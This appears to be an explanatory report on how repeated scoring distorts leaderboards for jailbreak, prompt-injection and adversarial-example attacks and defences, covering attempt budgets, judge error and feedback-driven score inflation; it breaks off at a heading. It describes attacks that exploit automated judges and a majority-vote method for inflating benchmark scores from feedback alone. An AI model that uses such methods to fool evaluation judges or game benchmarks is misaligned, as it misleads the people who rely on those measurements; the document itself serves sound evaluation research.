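# Adaptive overfitting on robustness leaderboards that can be queried many times

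## What is a robustness leaderboard, and how can repeated scoring distort it?

A robustness leaderboard is a public ranking of attacks on AI systems, or of defences against such attacks, by their scores on a common test. Researchers use these boards to choose attacks for safety testing and to judge whether defences are getting better. Many boards let entrants submit more than once and show them a score each time. An entrant who resubmits after seeing a score may rank higher because the attack or defence has improved, or because it now suits that particular test. The second effect is called adaptive overfitting, and researchers can't distinguish it from real improvement using the score alone.

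The attacks take several forms. An adversarial example is an input, classically an image, altered so that a classifier mislabels it. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two attacks on language models, jailbreaks and prompt injections, by whose wishes they defeat. In a jailbreak, the user gets the model to do something its designer meant it to refuse, while in a prompt injection, an outsider makes the system act against its user's wishes. NIST, the US standards agency, uses the term "agent hijacking" for indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker plants instructions in an email, website or code repository that an AI agent later reads.

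In this report, the target is the model or defended system under attack. A goal is one specific unwanted behaviour that the attacker tries to elicit from the target, and an attempt is one try at eliciting it. The judge, which can be a person, a rule or another model, decides whether the attempt succeeded.

### Two kinds of board

Some boards rank attacks. The usual score is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of goals, or sometimes of attempts, that the judge counts as successes. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) measured ASR on 50 harmful requests for each of eight attacks, and found that changing the judge or the number of attempts allowed could reverse the order of two attacks. Public contests often use a simple count of successes instead. Gray Swan, an AI security company that ran a red-teaming challenge with the UK AI Security Institute,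 ranked its red-teamers (people who attack a system to test it) by the number of unique breaks each found. The top five all found 924, so they were ranked by speed. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, put the prizes in the company's new contest at $300,000.

Other boards rank defences. The standard one for image classifiers is RobustBench (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), which grew to more than 120 evaluations. It scores each classifier by robust accuracy, the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly under every perturbation the rules allow. One of its boards allows any change that moves each pixel value by no more than 8 steps on a scale of 255. There are too many such changes to check them all, and computing the exact robust accuracy is NP-hard even for a network with a single layer. RobustBench therefore runs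 a fixed set of four attacks, called AutoAttack, and counts the images that the classifier still labels correctly. The result is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, because a stronger attack could make the classifier fail on more images.

Leaderboards for language models tend to reward a low ASR instead. Dziemian et al. (2026) ranked 13 models by the share of injection attempts that succeeded against each, which ranged from 0.5% to 8.5%. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes a newer design, in which the research organisation FAR.AI ranked four leading models by how much it would cost an attacker to jailbreak each one reliably. The highest cost was more than 100 times the lowest.

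### Measured scores and population scores

Whatever its unit, a leaderboard score is computed from a sample, and readers want to know about cases outside that sample. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, illustrate this with a clinical trial. Suppose 65% of the patients on a new treatment are alive after three years, against 40% on the old one. Those figures describe the patients in the trial, and concluding that the new treatment is better for other patients needs further support. An attack success rate (ASR) likewise estimates the probability that an attack succeeds over some wider population of goals and under some definition of success, but the people reporting it often don't state the population or the definition.

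The organisers of a board usually keep back a set of test items and use it only to compute scores. This is the holdout set, and *n* is the number of items in it. The population score is what an entry would get on average over fresh items from the same source. The overfitting gap is the difference between the two:

overfitting gap = measured score − population score

(Where the lowest ASR wins, a flattering error is a negative one. It is simpler to count the share of attacks that a defence resists, so that higher is always better, and the example below does so.)

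"From the same source" matters in that definition. *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions*, a machine learning textbook by Hardt and Recht (2021), explains that statistical generalisation means doing well on more data from the same source and does not guarantee good results on data from elsewhere. A jailbreak method can therefore have an overfitting gap of zero and still fail against next year's models.

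If an entry was finished before anybody saw a score, the gap between its measured and true robustness averages out to zero, because luck raises the measurement about as often as it lowers it. This is no longer true once somebody picks the entry with the highest score, because that choice tends to favor entries that were lucky.

### The best of 100 equal defences

Take 100 defences that are all equally good. Each one resists exactly half of all attacks in the population, so each has a population score of 50%, and the organisers test every one on 1,000 items. The standard deviation of a measured score is

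√(0.5 × 0.5 / 1,000) ≈ 0.016,

or 1.6 percentage points. Most entries land within a point or two of 50%. But the highest of 100 independent draws from a bell curve sits, on average, about 2.5 standard deviations above the middle, so the defence at the top of the board should measure about 50 + 2.5 × 1.6 = 54%. Its population score is still 50%. Run it on 1,000 new items and the extra four points will, on average, vanish.

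No entrant in this example did anything wrong or looked at a score before entering, so the four points come entirely from reporting the highest score. The same effect can hide a real improvement. If one of the 100 defences is replaced with one that has a population score of 52%, the new defence will finish first only about one time in eight.

The size of the bonus depends far more on the number of items than on the number of entries. Going from ten defences to a thousand raises the leader's expected score only from 52.4% to 55.1%. If the test had only 50 items, the number of requests that Nguyen and colleagues used, the best of 100 equal defences should score about 68%. This is a concern for attack boards, because small tests are common when each item requires a long search or a human judgement.

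The 54% figure assumes that entries succeed and fail independently. Real defences borrow from one another and tend to fail on the same items, which narrows the spread between their scores and reduces how much the winner gains from chance. The figure is therefore a better estimate for unrelated entries than for an actual leaderboard.

Feedback makes the distortion worse. Hardt and Recht show that when organisers score *k* submissions on the same holdout set, and entrants fix all of them in advance, the largest gap grows no faster than about √(log *k* / *n*), which is the slow growth in the example. If each submission may depend on earlier scores, the worst case grows like √(*k* / *n*), and an entrant can reach that rate simply by taking a majority vote over random guesses that happened to score well.

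*How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) stresses that the problem persists even when the test set is hidden and no test examples leak into training, because the scores themselves carry information about the hidden items. Limiting one's own submissions also helps little if everyone else's results are public. *The Benchmark Lottery* (Dehghani, Tay and colleagues, 2021) calls benchmarks "stateful" because each new entry starts from the published scores, settings and code of earlier entries. It compares extra access to the test set to buying more lottery tickets.

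On some leaderboards, nobody outside a team can tell how many variants it has scored. Croce and colleagues publish the code that runs the RobustBench evaluation, and the test images are also public, so a team can score 100 variants in private and submit one. The board then shows *k* = 1 for that team, although the true value is 100.

### Two meanings of "adaptive"

Security researchers and statisticians mean different things by "adaptive". In security, an adaptive attack is one designed against a particular defence. Nasr and colleagues regard such attacks as the only convincing test. They fitted attacks to each of 12 published defences. Most of these defences had originally reported an attack success rate near zero, but the fitted attacks raised it above 90% for most of the 12. On this view, an evaluation without adaptive attacks measures little more than how well a defence copes with attackers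 who don't know about it.

In statistics, "adaptive" describes how a submission relates to the test data. Google Research's *The reusable holdout* (2015) explains that once a team changes its model in response to a holdout score, the model depends on the holdout data, and the usual guarantee behind a holdout test no longer applies. The team's public score may then keep rising while the model's true performance stays the same.

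An evaluator wants the first sort of adaptivity and has reason to fear the second, and either can occur without the other. If a researcher reads a defence's source code, designs an attack for it, and has the organisers score that attack once on goals the researcher has never seen, the attack is fully adaptive in the security sense, but adaptive overfitting cannot affect its score. If a researcher instead submits an off-the-shelf attack with forty different settings, choosing each in light of the last score, and reports the best score, that score is suspect even though no defence influenced the attack's design.

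### Two feedback loops

The same care is necessary with the idea of "trying again", because an attacker on a benchmark does it at two levels.

At the lower level, the attacker searches for an input that breaks one target on one goal. The attacker sends something, looks at the response, changes the input and sends it again. This can take a great many attempts: Nasr and colleagues note that one widely used automated search makes 512 queries at each of 500 steps, or 256,000 in all. None of this is overfitting in any objectionable sense. Real attackers search in just this way, and an input that fits one target perfectly is exactly what they want. (How many attempts to allow, and how to compare attacks that used different numbers, is a separate problem.)

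At the upper level, a researcher develops a method meant to produce successful attacks on many goals and many targets, and tunes it by watching its overall score on the benchmark. The benchmark has a fixed list of goals, a fixed set of targets and a fixed judge. Each time the researcher keeps a change because it raised the score, the method may have become better at attacking models in general, or it may have overfit, becoming better only at these goals, these targets and the quirks of this judge.

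Chouldechova and colleagues use a notation that makes the upper loop easy to see. They treat a jailbreaking method as a procedure that takes a system, a set of prompts and a judge, and returns a set of attacks. The evaluator then scores those attacks using a system, a set of prompts and a judge, which may be the same three. If all three are the same, the attack success rate (ASR) measures how well the method did on the material it was built around. That is enough for a narrow question, such as whether a particular model fails on 50 particular requests, but it is little evidence of how well the method works in general.

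Croce and colleagues feared that new defences on RobustBench would over-adapt to AutoAttack, because everyone knows which four attacks a defence has to survive. They therefore invited outsiders to submit results from attacks designed against individual entries. They also observed that researchers habitually tested new attacks on the same two well-known defended models per dataset, and suspected that some attacks already overfit to those two. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, connects such worries to Goodhart's law, the warning that a statistic loses its value as a measure once people compete on it.

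### One break versus a rate

Overfitting affects some results more than others. If an attacker finds an input that makes a model do something it must never do, and a careful human check confirms it, that single case proves the model has the weakness. The proof holds even if the attacker made a million attempts or read every score on the leaderboard first.

A successful example "demonstrates a vulnerability", as Nguyen and colleagues put it, but it doesn't show how consistently the attack works across requests and models. Saying that an attack succeeds on 80% of goals, or that it is stronger than another attack, is a claim about cases that nobody tested. Selection and feedback can inflate such claims. Nasr and colleagues checked their successful attacks by hand to make sure that none merely exploited the scoring, and concluded that the defences fail. They also warned that their percentages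 are not necessarily comparable from one defence to the next.

No single result can prove a defence robust the way one successful attack can prove it breakable. However many attacks a defence survives, the next may succeed, so a claim of robustness always goes beyond the evidence. The best claims state how far the evidence goes. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak (one that works across many requests) costing less than an estimated $14,000 against Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, which leaves open what an attacker with more money to spend might find.

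It is unclear whether a high ASR on an attack board carries over to new goals and new targets. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026), a model trained to produce attacks reached an ASR of 85% on the kinds of goals it had trained for, up from 34% for an untrained baseline. On other kinds of goals it reached 29%, up from 21%. Those other goals were also harder for the baseline, and a different judge scored them, so the drop from 85% to 29% is not an overfitting gap. Still, the gain was 51 points on the familiar kinds of goals and only 8 on the others, and on some of the unfamiliar goals the success rate peaked before training had finished.

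Submissions to a leaderboard that ranks defences can overfit in two ways, because the scores depend on both a sample of inputs and a choice of attacks. Fresh inputs can expose a defence that has overfitted to the holdout set, but one that has overfitted to the attacks will keep scoring well on new images or prompts until someone writes a new attack.

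## What does an attack success rate measure when many attempts are allowed?

Suppose an attack has a 1% chance of breaking a target on a certain goal each time the attacker tries it. In 90 attempts, the attacker will get at least one success about 60% of the time, and in 400 attempts about 98% of the time. Nguyen and colleagues use these figures to show how far a success rate can climb while the attack stays exactly the same. An attempt that succeeds with probability *p* fails with probability 1 − *p*, so *K* independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*K*, which gives

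P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*.

(Capital *K* counts attempts on one goal. It has nothing to do with lower-case *k*, the number of submissions to a leaderboard.)

Chouldechova and colleagues point out that published attack success rates usually give the share of goals achieved, although the term suggests the share of attacks that work, and that researchers can raise the rate simply by allowing more attempts per goal. The rate after one attempt (ASR@1) and the rate after 100 attempts (ASR@100) are therefore different quantities, and which one matters depends on the threat. An attacker with a script can try thousands of times, while a criminal who plants one malicious email may get a single chance.

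A larger attempt budget raises the measured score and the population score together, so it does not cause overfitting. If an attack breaks 60% of a benchmark's goals within 90 attempts, it should also break about 60% of fresh goals from the same source within 90 attempts.

Picking the best of many results can still cause overfitting, depending on what the researcher picks. Chouldechova and colleagues found that jailbreak papers use "Top-1" in two senses. Some researchers run many variants of an attack on each goal and count the goal as broken if any variant works. Others compute a separate ASR for each variant over all the goals and report the highest. If 20 variants each have a 30% chance of breaking any goal and succeed independently, the highest ASR among them on a benchmark of 50 goals will be about 42%. That variant scores above 30% for the same reason that the best of 100 equal defences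 looked better than it was, and its ASR will fall back to about 30% on new goals. Trying all 20 variants on each goal will break almost every goal, both on the benchmark and among new goals.

### Goals of unequal difficulty

The formula above holds for one goal. A benchmark has many, and putting their average success probability into the formula gives too high an answer. Suppose each attempt has a 2% chance of success on half the goals and no chance on the other half. The average is 1%, so the formula predicts success on 60% of goals within 90 attempts at each. The actual figure would be 42%, because attacks would succeed on 84% of the first half and none of the second.

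The error can be large in practice. VentureBeat reported figures from the system card (the safety document published with a model) for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. When the model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single prompt injection attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. If every scenario had been equally vulnerable, the rate would have passed 98% by the 20th attempt. It was only 78.6% by the 200th, probably because some scenarios were much harder to break than others. Safeguards reduced the 200-attempt rate to 57.1%, and in a constrained coding environment it was 0%. An injection rate for this model is therefore incomplete without the setting, the safeguards and the number of attempts.

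A better method estimates the success rate goal by goal. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, worked out how to do this for programming problems, where a model also gets several tries and needs only one to work. The evaluator makes *m* attempts on each goal, with *m* at least as large as *K*, and counts the successes, *c*. The estimate for that goal is

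1 − C(*m* − *c*, *K*) / C(*m*, *K*),

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. The fraction is the share of all possible sets of *K* recorded attempts that contain no success. The evaluator then averages the estimates over all the goals.

Suppose one of ten attempts on a goal succeeded and the evaluator wants ASR@5. Half of all possible sets of five attempts include the successful one, so the estimate is 50%. A shortcut is to take *p* as one in ten and calculate 1 − 0.9^5, which gives 41%, but Chen and colleagues show that this is biased downward. The same formula gives too high a number when the evaluator first averages *p* over unequal goals, and too low a number when the evaluator uses a noisy *p* for each goal.

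### Forecasting larger budgets

The unbiased estimate requires at least *K* attempts on every goal, which is a lot to run when *K* is 1,000. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to predict the rest of the curve from its values at small *K*.

*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) explains the shape of the curve. For any one request, the chance that every attempt has failed shrinks exponentially with the number of attempts. Across a benchmark, the share of requests that have not yet succeeded often shrinks much more slowly, as a power of the number of attempts, because a small group of very hard requests makes up more and more of what remains. The paper reports this pattern in attacks on several leading models, using 159 requests from HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests. Llama 3 8B was an exception, but one consistent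 with the explanation. Every request succeeded against it within the allowed number of attempts, so it had no group of very hard requests, and its curve rose faster than a power law.

*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a small number of attempts to forecast the attack success rate at a larger number. It assumes that the success probabilities of the goals follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. The share of goals still unbroken after *K* attempts then shrinks roughly in proportion to *K*^−α, where α depends on how many very hard goals there are. If α is 0.4 and 20% of goals remain unbroken after 100 attempts, about 8% should remain after 1,000. Across three attacks, two targets and two judges, the method used 100 attempts per goal to predict ASR@1000, the success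 rate with 1,000 attempts, with an average error of 1.66 percentage points. Treating every goal still unbroken after 100 attempts as unbreakable gave an average error of 12.04 points, because many of those goals are broken later.

In the same experiments, the ranking of two attacks on GPT-4.1-mini changed with the number of attempts. The attack with the lower ASR@1 had overtaken the other by the 15th attempt, and after 1,000 attempts it led by 92.6% to 75.2%. Leaderboards that allow one attempt and 15 attempts would therefore rank the two attacks in opposite orders, and both rankings would be correct.

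Forecasts far beyond the data are less certain because they depend on the hardest goals, about which a short test reveals almost nothing. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) reports many goals on which all 100 draws failed, and others on which nearly every draw succeeded. A single Beta curve could not fit both groups, so the paper added a group of goals with zero chance of success, which limits the ASR however many attempts are allowed. *Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) also disputes the fixed power law, but in its model every goal is eventually achieved, and the share not yet achieved shrinks faster than a power law by a growing margin. Fitted to at most 100 attempts, Biroli's model predicted results at up to 10,000, though only for small open models and mostly for attacks that need access to a model's internals.

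A hundred attempts are too few to settle the disagreement. If each attempt has a 0.05% chance of success, there is a 95% chance that all 100 will fail, so the goal will usually look unbreakable. Over 10,000 attempts, the chance of at least one success is more than 99%. An ASR@10,000 calculated from 100 attempts is therefore a forecast, and leaderboards should label it as one.

### Comparisons that mix budgets

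Unequal numbers of attempts have made comparisons misleading in well-known work. Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined a 2023 paper by Huang and colleagues, which reported an ASR of 0.89 for its own method on Llama 2 13B and 0.31 for an established rival. The new method drew eight responses under each of 49 sampling settings, and a scoring model chose the most promising of the resulting 392 responses per goal. The rival got one final response. With 392 attempts, even an attack with a 1% chance of success per attempt will succeed at least once 98% of the time. The rival also needed substantial computation, since it ran 500 optimisation steps to produce its response, but the two ASRs still measure different things. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that a fairer test would have scored 392 of the rival's intermediate versions.

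They then tested whether the sampling settings mattered, drawing 49 responses to each of 100 requests under every setting. The average one-shot ASR stayed near 0.2 except at the highest temperatures (temperature controls how random a model's output is), but the best-of-49 ASR rose with temperature.

The average ASR can stay flat while the best-of-49 ASR rises if the successes are spread over more goals. If attacks always succeed on two of ten goals and never on the other eight, the one-shot ASR and the best-of-49 ASR are both 20%. If each attempt instead has a 20% chance of success on every goal, the one-shot ASR is still 20%, but the best-of-49 ASR is practically 100%. Higher temperatures had a milder version of this effect. They lowered the chance of success on many requests but raised it on others from almost zero to slightly higher, which was enough to increase the best-of-49 ASR.

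The success of elaborate jailbreaks may come partly from the number of tries rather than from the jailbreaks themselves. A large comparison by Chu and colleagues reported the best of about 50 tries for each of 17 jailbreaks, but its baseline tried each plain request only once. On Llama 2 7B, that baseline had a success rate of 0.31. When Chouldechova and colleagues reran the baseline with 50 tries per request at a high temperature, the success rate was 0.83. In the original study, the best jailbreak scored 0.88 and most scored below 0.6.

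The judge behind the 0.83 figure was similar but not identical to the original, and some of the 160 requests are barely harmful. Among ten requests in the political activities category, Chouldechova and colleagues found only one whose answer would clearly violate the OpenAI policy it was meant to test. But easy requests raise the success rates of both the baseline and the jailbreaks, so a jailbreak still has to beat plain repetition with the same number of tries before anyone can credit its design.

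An attack's success rate depends on how its attempts are arranged as well as how many it gets. Nguyen and colleagues compared two attacks, DeepInception and a rewriting attack, on the model Vicuna. In the original set-up, DeepInception got one response per goal and scored 32%, while the rewriting attack ran five parallel searches of up to five rounds each and scored 64%. The researchers then gave DeepInception five responses per goal and cut the rewriting attack to a single search of up to five rounds. DeepInception rose to 66%, while the rewriting attack fell to 16%. Because the rewriting attack lost starting points as well as responses, the experiment cannot show how much of its fall came from the smaller budget alone.

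Nguyen and colleagues do not claim that these differences are statistically significant. With 50 goals, random variation in the choice of goals gives the gap between two attacks a standard error of about 9 points, so it is unlikely to explain gaps of 32 and 50 points. But they ran the full experiment only once, and nobody knows how much the scores would change if the same attacks ran again.

### How judge error changes the rate

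Real judges make mistakes, which the discussion so far has ignored. In the same benchmark, the choice of judge changed scores even more than the number of attempts did. Nguyen and colleagues tried their eight attacks and 50 requests on each of three open models (Llama 2 7B, Vicuna 7B and Qwen3 8B) and scored the results in three ways. A keyword rule counted an attack as successful if the response contained none of the listed refusal phrases. A trained classifier assigned each response a risk score. A larger language model, Qwen3-30B, graded whether the response refused and how specific and convincing it was.

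Attacks that translated requests into less common languages succeeded in 144 of 150 cases (96.0%) under the keyword rule, 62.7% under the classifier, and 4 of 150 (2.7%) under the Qwen3 judge. They ranked first of eight under the keyword rule and the classifier, and last under Qwen3. The researchers read the 50 final responses from Vicuna and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. Such a response gives the attacker nothing useful, but the keyword rule counts it as a success because it contains no refusal.

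Qwen3 is not simply the strictest judge, because DeepInception scored 37.3% under Qwen3 but zero under the classifier on all three models. The judges may differ in their errors or in their definitions of success, and the researchers had no independent human labels to tell which.

Where such labels exist, a short calculation gives the size of the bias. Let *a* be the true success rate. The judge's true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that it accepts, and its false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of failures that it wrongly accepts. A fraction *a* of responses are real successes, and the judge accepts TPR × *a* of the total from among them. The remaining 1 − *a* are failures, and they add FPR × (1 − *a*). So

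expected ASR = TPR × *a* + FPR × (1 − *a*).

Chouldechova and colleagues use this to show that two equally vulnerable systems can get different scores from the same judge. In their example, both systems have a true ASR of 50%, and the judge is right 80% of the time on each. If the judge labels 90% of real successes and 30% of failures as successes on one system, the expected ASR is 60%. If it labels 76% and 16% as successes on the other, the expected ASR is 46%. The 14-point gap comes entirely from the judge, and checking its overall accuracy would not reveal the gap.

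Changing the judge has also reversed the ranking of real models. In results that Chouldechova and colleagues cite, a rule-based judge gave one attack an ASR of 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a ChatGPT judge gave it 64% on Haiku and 36% on Sonnet. At least one of these rankings is wrong about which model was easier to break, unless the judges were measuring different things.

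The equation can also run backwards. An evaluator who knows both error rates can estimate the true rate as

*a* = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

In the example, (0.60 − 0.30) / (0.90 − 0.30) gives the correct 50%. The calculation requires human labels for a sample of responses from each target and each attack, since error rates measured on one target or attack may not hold for another.

### Selection multiplies false positives

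A judge's mistakes inflate the attack success rate (ASR) more when many attempts are allowed. If the judge wrongly accepts a fraction *f* of failed responses, and its mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one false success in *K* failed attempts is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*K*. With an error rate of 1%, a target that never complied would still get an ASR of about 39% after 50 attempts and 63% after 100. A judge that is accurate enough for single responses can therefore be useless for best-of-100 scores, so evaluators need to check its errors per goal, after the best attempt has been selected.

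The 63% figure is calculated as if the judge's mistakes were independent. Judges tend to misread certain kinds of response repeatedly, so false successes may be concentrated in a few goals, which would lower the figure. It could be higher if an attack steers the target towards responses that the judge misreads.

One experiment by Nguyen and colleagues shows the effects of both budget and judge. They sent Llama 2 the 50 requests without any jailbreak. With one response per request, all three judges gave an ASR of 0%. With 100 responses per request, the keyword rule gave 100%, the classifier 80% and Qwen3 50%. One of the researchers read the responses informally and estimated the true figure at around 42%. By that estimate, repetition alone produced real successes on about 20 of the 50 requests, and the keyword rule added the rest by accepting responses that included incoherent text. The researcher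 followed no written criteria, so this split is approximate.

A language model judge that samples its verdicts at random may also call the same response harmful once and safe the next time. In *The Great Pretender*, Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) tested four attacks on five models and required a judge to return ten verdicts of "harmful" in a row instead of one. ASR fell by 12 to 24 points in every configuration, although the order of the attacks did not change. The drop disappeared when they removed the judge's randomness, so it came from the judge's inconsistency alone.

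Inflation probably doesn't explain all of that fall. Requiring ten verdicts in a row also rejects real successes, because a judge that recognises a real success 95% of the time will pass it ten times in a row only 60% of the time. The test set also had only ten prompts, so one changed outcome moves a score by ten points. Removing the randomness from a judge doesn't make it accurate, because it may then make the same mistake every time.

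### Attacks that exploit the judge

An attack exploits its judge, whether or not anyone intends it, when its search favours responses that the judge wrongly accepts. A search that keeps whatever scores well will keep false positives along with real successes, and the more responses it covers, the more false positives it will find.

Judges have counted failed attacks as successes in several documented cases. The judge used by Huang and colleagues flagged responses that consisted only of a technical marker, such as the one that ends a text, and the researchers had to filter them out. Chouldechova and colleagues cite work by Mei and colleagues in which commonly used judges counted hallucinated responses as successes because they looked compliant, though they contained nothing real. Attacks that confuse the target may produce more of these responses than attacks that persuade it, and so have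 a higher ASR despite worse results.

The risk grows when the same judge guides the search and produces the final score. Monteuuis and colleagues found that adding randomness to the judge during the search changed the final ASR by up to 30 points for a repeated-sampling attack with the larger of their two judges. The noisy judge accepted weak responses, and the problem was worse when the same model also did the final scoring. For the other attacks, the effect was at most 8 points.

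Using the same judge to guide an attack and score it does not always inflate the score. In the benchmark by Nguyen and colleagues, Qwen3-30B guided an attack called PAIR and later scored it. PAIR averaged 21% under that judge and 46% under the classifier, which had played no part in the search. A separate judge for the final score is still safer, but it helps only if its mistakes differ from the first judge's. Huang and colleagues used one model to select responses and another to score them, but trained both in the same way on different data, so the two may well make the same mistakes. When Chouldechova and colleagues had the final judge select the responses too, the ASR rose only modestly.

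### Telling budget, judge error and overfitting apart

A larger attempt budget, judge error and adaptive overfitting can all produce the same rise in a leaderboard entry's attack success rate. An evaluator can tell these causes apart by freezing the entry and changing one part of the test at a time, each time also running a comparison attack that nobody tuned on the benchmark.

| What the evaluator changes | What stays fixed | What a smaller lead points to |
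|---|---|---|
| Gives both attacks the same number of attempts per goal | Goals, targets, judge | A larger attempt budget |
| Has people label the saved responses without knowing which attack produced them | Goals, targets, attempts | Judge error |
| Runs both attacks on fresh goals from the same source | Targets, attempts, human labelling | Overfitting to the goals |

The comparison attack is necessary because the fresh goals may happen to be harder than the old ones. If both attacks lose ten points on the fresh goals, the goals are harder, but if only the tuned attack does, it had overfitted.

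Suppose a new entry scores 80% with 100 attempts per goal, and the comparison attack scores 45% with ten, a lead of 35 points. With ten attempts each, the lead shrinks to 17 points. Replacing the judge's labels with human labels cuts it to 13, and testing on fresh goals cuts it to 6. The larger budget therefore accounted for 18 points of the lead, judge error for 4 and overfitting for 7, which leaves 6 points of real improvement. The split can depend on the order of these corrections, since a larger budget also gives the judge more chances to err.

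An entrant who tunes an attack over many submissions may fit it to the judge's quirks. Testing on fresh goals would not reveal this overfitting, because those quirks work just as well there. Human labels will expose the false successes, but not whether feedback caused them. To find out, the evaluator can compare the share of failed responses that the judge wrongly accepts in the entrant's first and last submissions. If that share rises from 2% to 10%, the tuning has probably fitted the attack to the judge's errors.

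Comparing success rates on old and fresh goals takes more goals than many benchmarks have. With 50 goals in each set, the difference between two success rates near 50% has a standard error of about 10 points, so the 7-point drop in the example couldn't be distinguished from chance variation. The evaluator would need roughly 400 goals in each set to reduce the standard error to half the size of that drop.

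## How far can feedback alone inflate a score?

An entrant with no skill can climb a leaderboard using only the scores it returns. How far the entrant climbs depends on the number of submissions *k*, the number of holdout items *n*, and whether later submissions use earlier scores. The mathematics is simplest on a classification board, where each item has a hidden label, a submission is a list of guessed labels, and the score is the share of guesses that are right. The same reasoning applies to boards that rank attacks.

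### Submissions fixed in advance

Take an entry that its author finished before seeing any score. Its measured score is the average of *n* independent results, each 0 or 1, and Hoeffding's inequality limits how far such an average can stray from its expected value:

P(|measured − population| > ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2ε²*n*).

With *k* entries, the chance that at least one strays by more than ε is no greater than the sum of the *k* separate chances. This step is called the union bound, and it gives

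P(at least one entry is off by more than ε) ≤ 2*k* exp(−2ε²*n*).

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, start from this inequality in their study of competition leaderboards. Setting the right-hand side to 5% and solving for ε gives

ε = √(ln(40*k*) / (2*n*)),

which is the √(log *k* / *n*) rate. On a board with 1,000 items, the limit is 4.3 percentage points for one entry, 6.4 for 100 entries and 9.4 for a million. This slow growth holds only as long as nobody revises an entry after seeing a score.

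The first step fails when entrants use earlier scores to revise their submissions. Hoeffding's inequality applies only to a submission chosen without any information about the test items, and earlier scores provide some. The union bound can't fix this because it only adds up the error probabilities calculated for each submission, and those are now wrong.

The textbook remedy is a fresh holdout set for every submission, so 100 submissions need 100 sets. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2014) points out that reporting plain averages from one reused set requires about as much data in the worst case. The number of items needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of queries when they are adaptive, but only with the logarithm of that number when they are fixed in advance.

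### A majority vote over random guesses

Blum and Hardt's boosting attack is a simple way to exploit the feedback. Each item on the board has one of two labels, and the entrant doesn't know which.

1. The entrant submits *k* labellings, each made by tossing a coin for every item.
2. The board returns a score for each.
3. The entrant keeps the labellings that scored at least half and discards the others.
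4. For each item, the entrant's final guess is the label that most of the kept labellings chose.

With 1,000 items and 100 random labellings, the final submission should score about 57%, although its population score is 50%. The scores of the random labellings have a standard deviation of 1/(2√*n*), or 1.6 points. The kept labellings, which are those that score above 50%, are on average about 0.8 standard deviations above it. A typical kept labelling therefore scores 51.26%, which is also its chance of being right on any particular item.

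About 50 labellings survive, and each counts as one vote on every item. Right votes outnumber wrong ones by an average of 50 × (0.5126 − 0.4874) ≈ 1.3 per item. The standard deviation of this margin is about √50 ≈ 7 votes, so the average margin is about 0.18 standard deviations above zero. Under a normal approximation, the right label has about a 57% chance of winning the vote.

The same steps give the general rate. The average lead of the right label grows in proportion to *k*/√*n*, and the random spread in proportion to √*k*. Dividing one by the other leaves √(*k*/*n*), and with the constants filled in,

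inflation ≈ 0.23 × √(*k*/*n*),

as long as *k* is well below *n*. The table compares this vote with simply reporting the luckiest of the random labellings, on a board with 1,000 items.

| Random labellings scored | Expected score of the best one | Expected score of the majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 52% | 52% |
| 100 | 54% | 57% |
| 1,000 | 55% | 71% |
| 10,000 | 56% | 96% |

At 100 submissions, the gain from the vote exceeds the 6.4-point limit that would hold for fixed entries. To keep that gain to one point, the organisers would need about 50,000 items, and ten times as many items for every tenfold increase in submissions.

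Blum and Hardt simulated the attack on a leaderboard with 12,000 labels, of which 4,000 counted towards the public score. The entrant didn't need to know which labels counted. The public score of the final submission rose well above its true value, while the score on the other 8,000 labels stayed close to one half.

Rounding the scores is a weak defence. Blum and Hardt proved that the attack still achieves the √(*k*/*n*) rate when every returned score is off by as much as 1/√*n*, which is 3.2 percentage points on a board with 1,000 items. The competition site Kaggle rounded its scores to the fifth decimal place, far too finely to hinder the attack.

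Delaying scores wouldn't stop the attack either, because an entrant can write all the random labellings before seeing any score and use feedback only in the final submission. Dwork and colleagues similarly note that, in data analysis generally, a number of queries proportional to *n*, all fixed in advance, can be enough to reconstruct nearly the whole dataset, and a single further query can then exploit it.

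An entrant can also gain more from the same scores by weighting each labelling by its score, as Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019) do in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse*. A labelling that scores 54% then counts for more than one that scores 50.5%, and one that scores well below 50% counts as evidence for the opposite labels. In the example with 1,000 items and 100 submissions, this weighting would raise the final score from 57% to about 62%.

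They also proved a limit on how much any entrant without prior knowledge can inflate a score, using an argument that repairs the union bound. For any sequence of *k* scores fixed in advance, an entrant who receives exactly those scores will produce a particular final submission. That submission doesn't depend on the hidden labels, so Hoeffding's inequality applies to it. Each score can take *n* + 1 values, so there are at most (*n* + 1)^*k* sequences. Applying the union bound to all of them replaces log *k* in the old formula with *k* log(*n* + 1), so the inflation is at most of order √(*k* log *n* / *n*). The majority vote's inflation is therefore within a logarithmic factor of the largest possible.

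### Can a better scoring rule prevent it?

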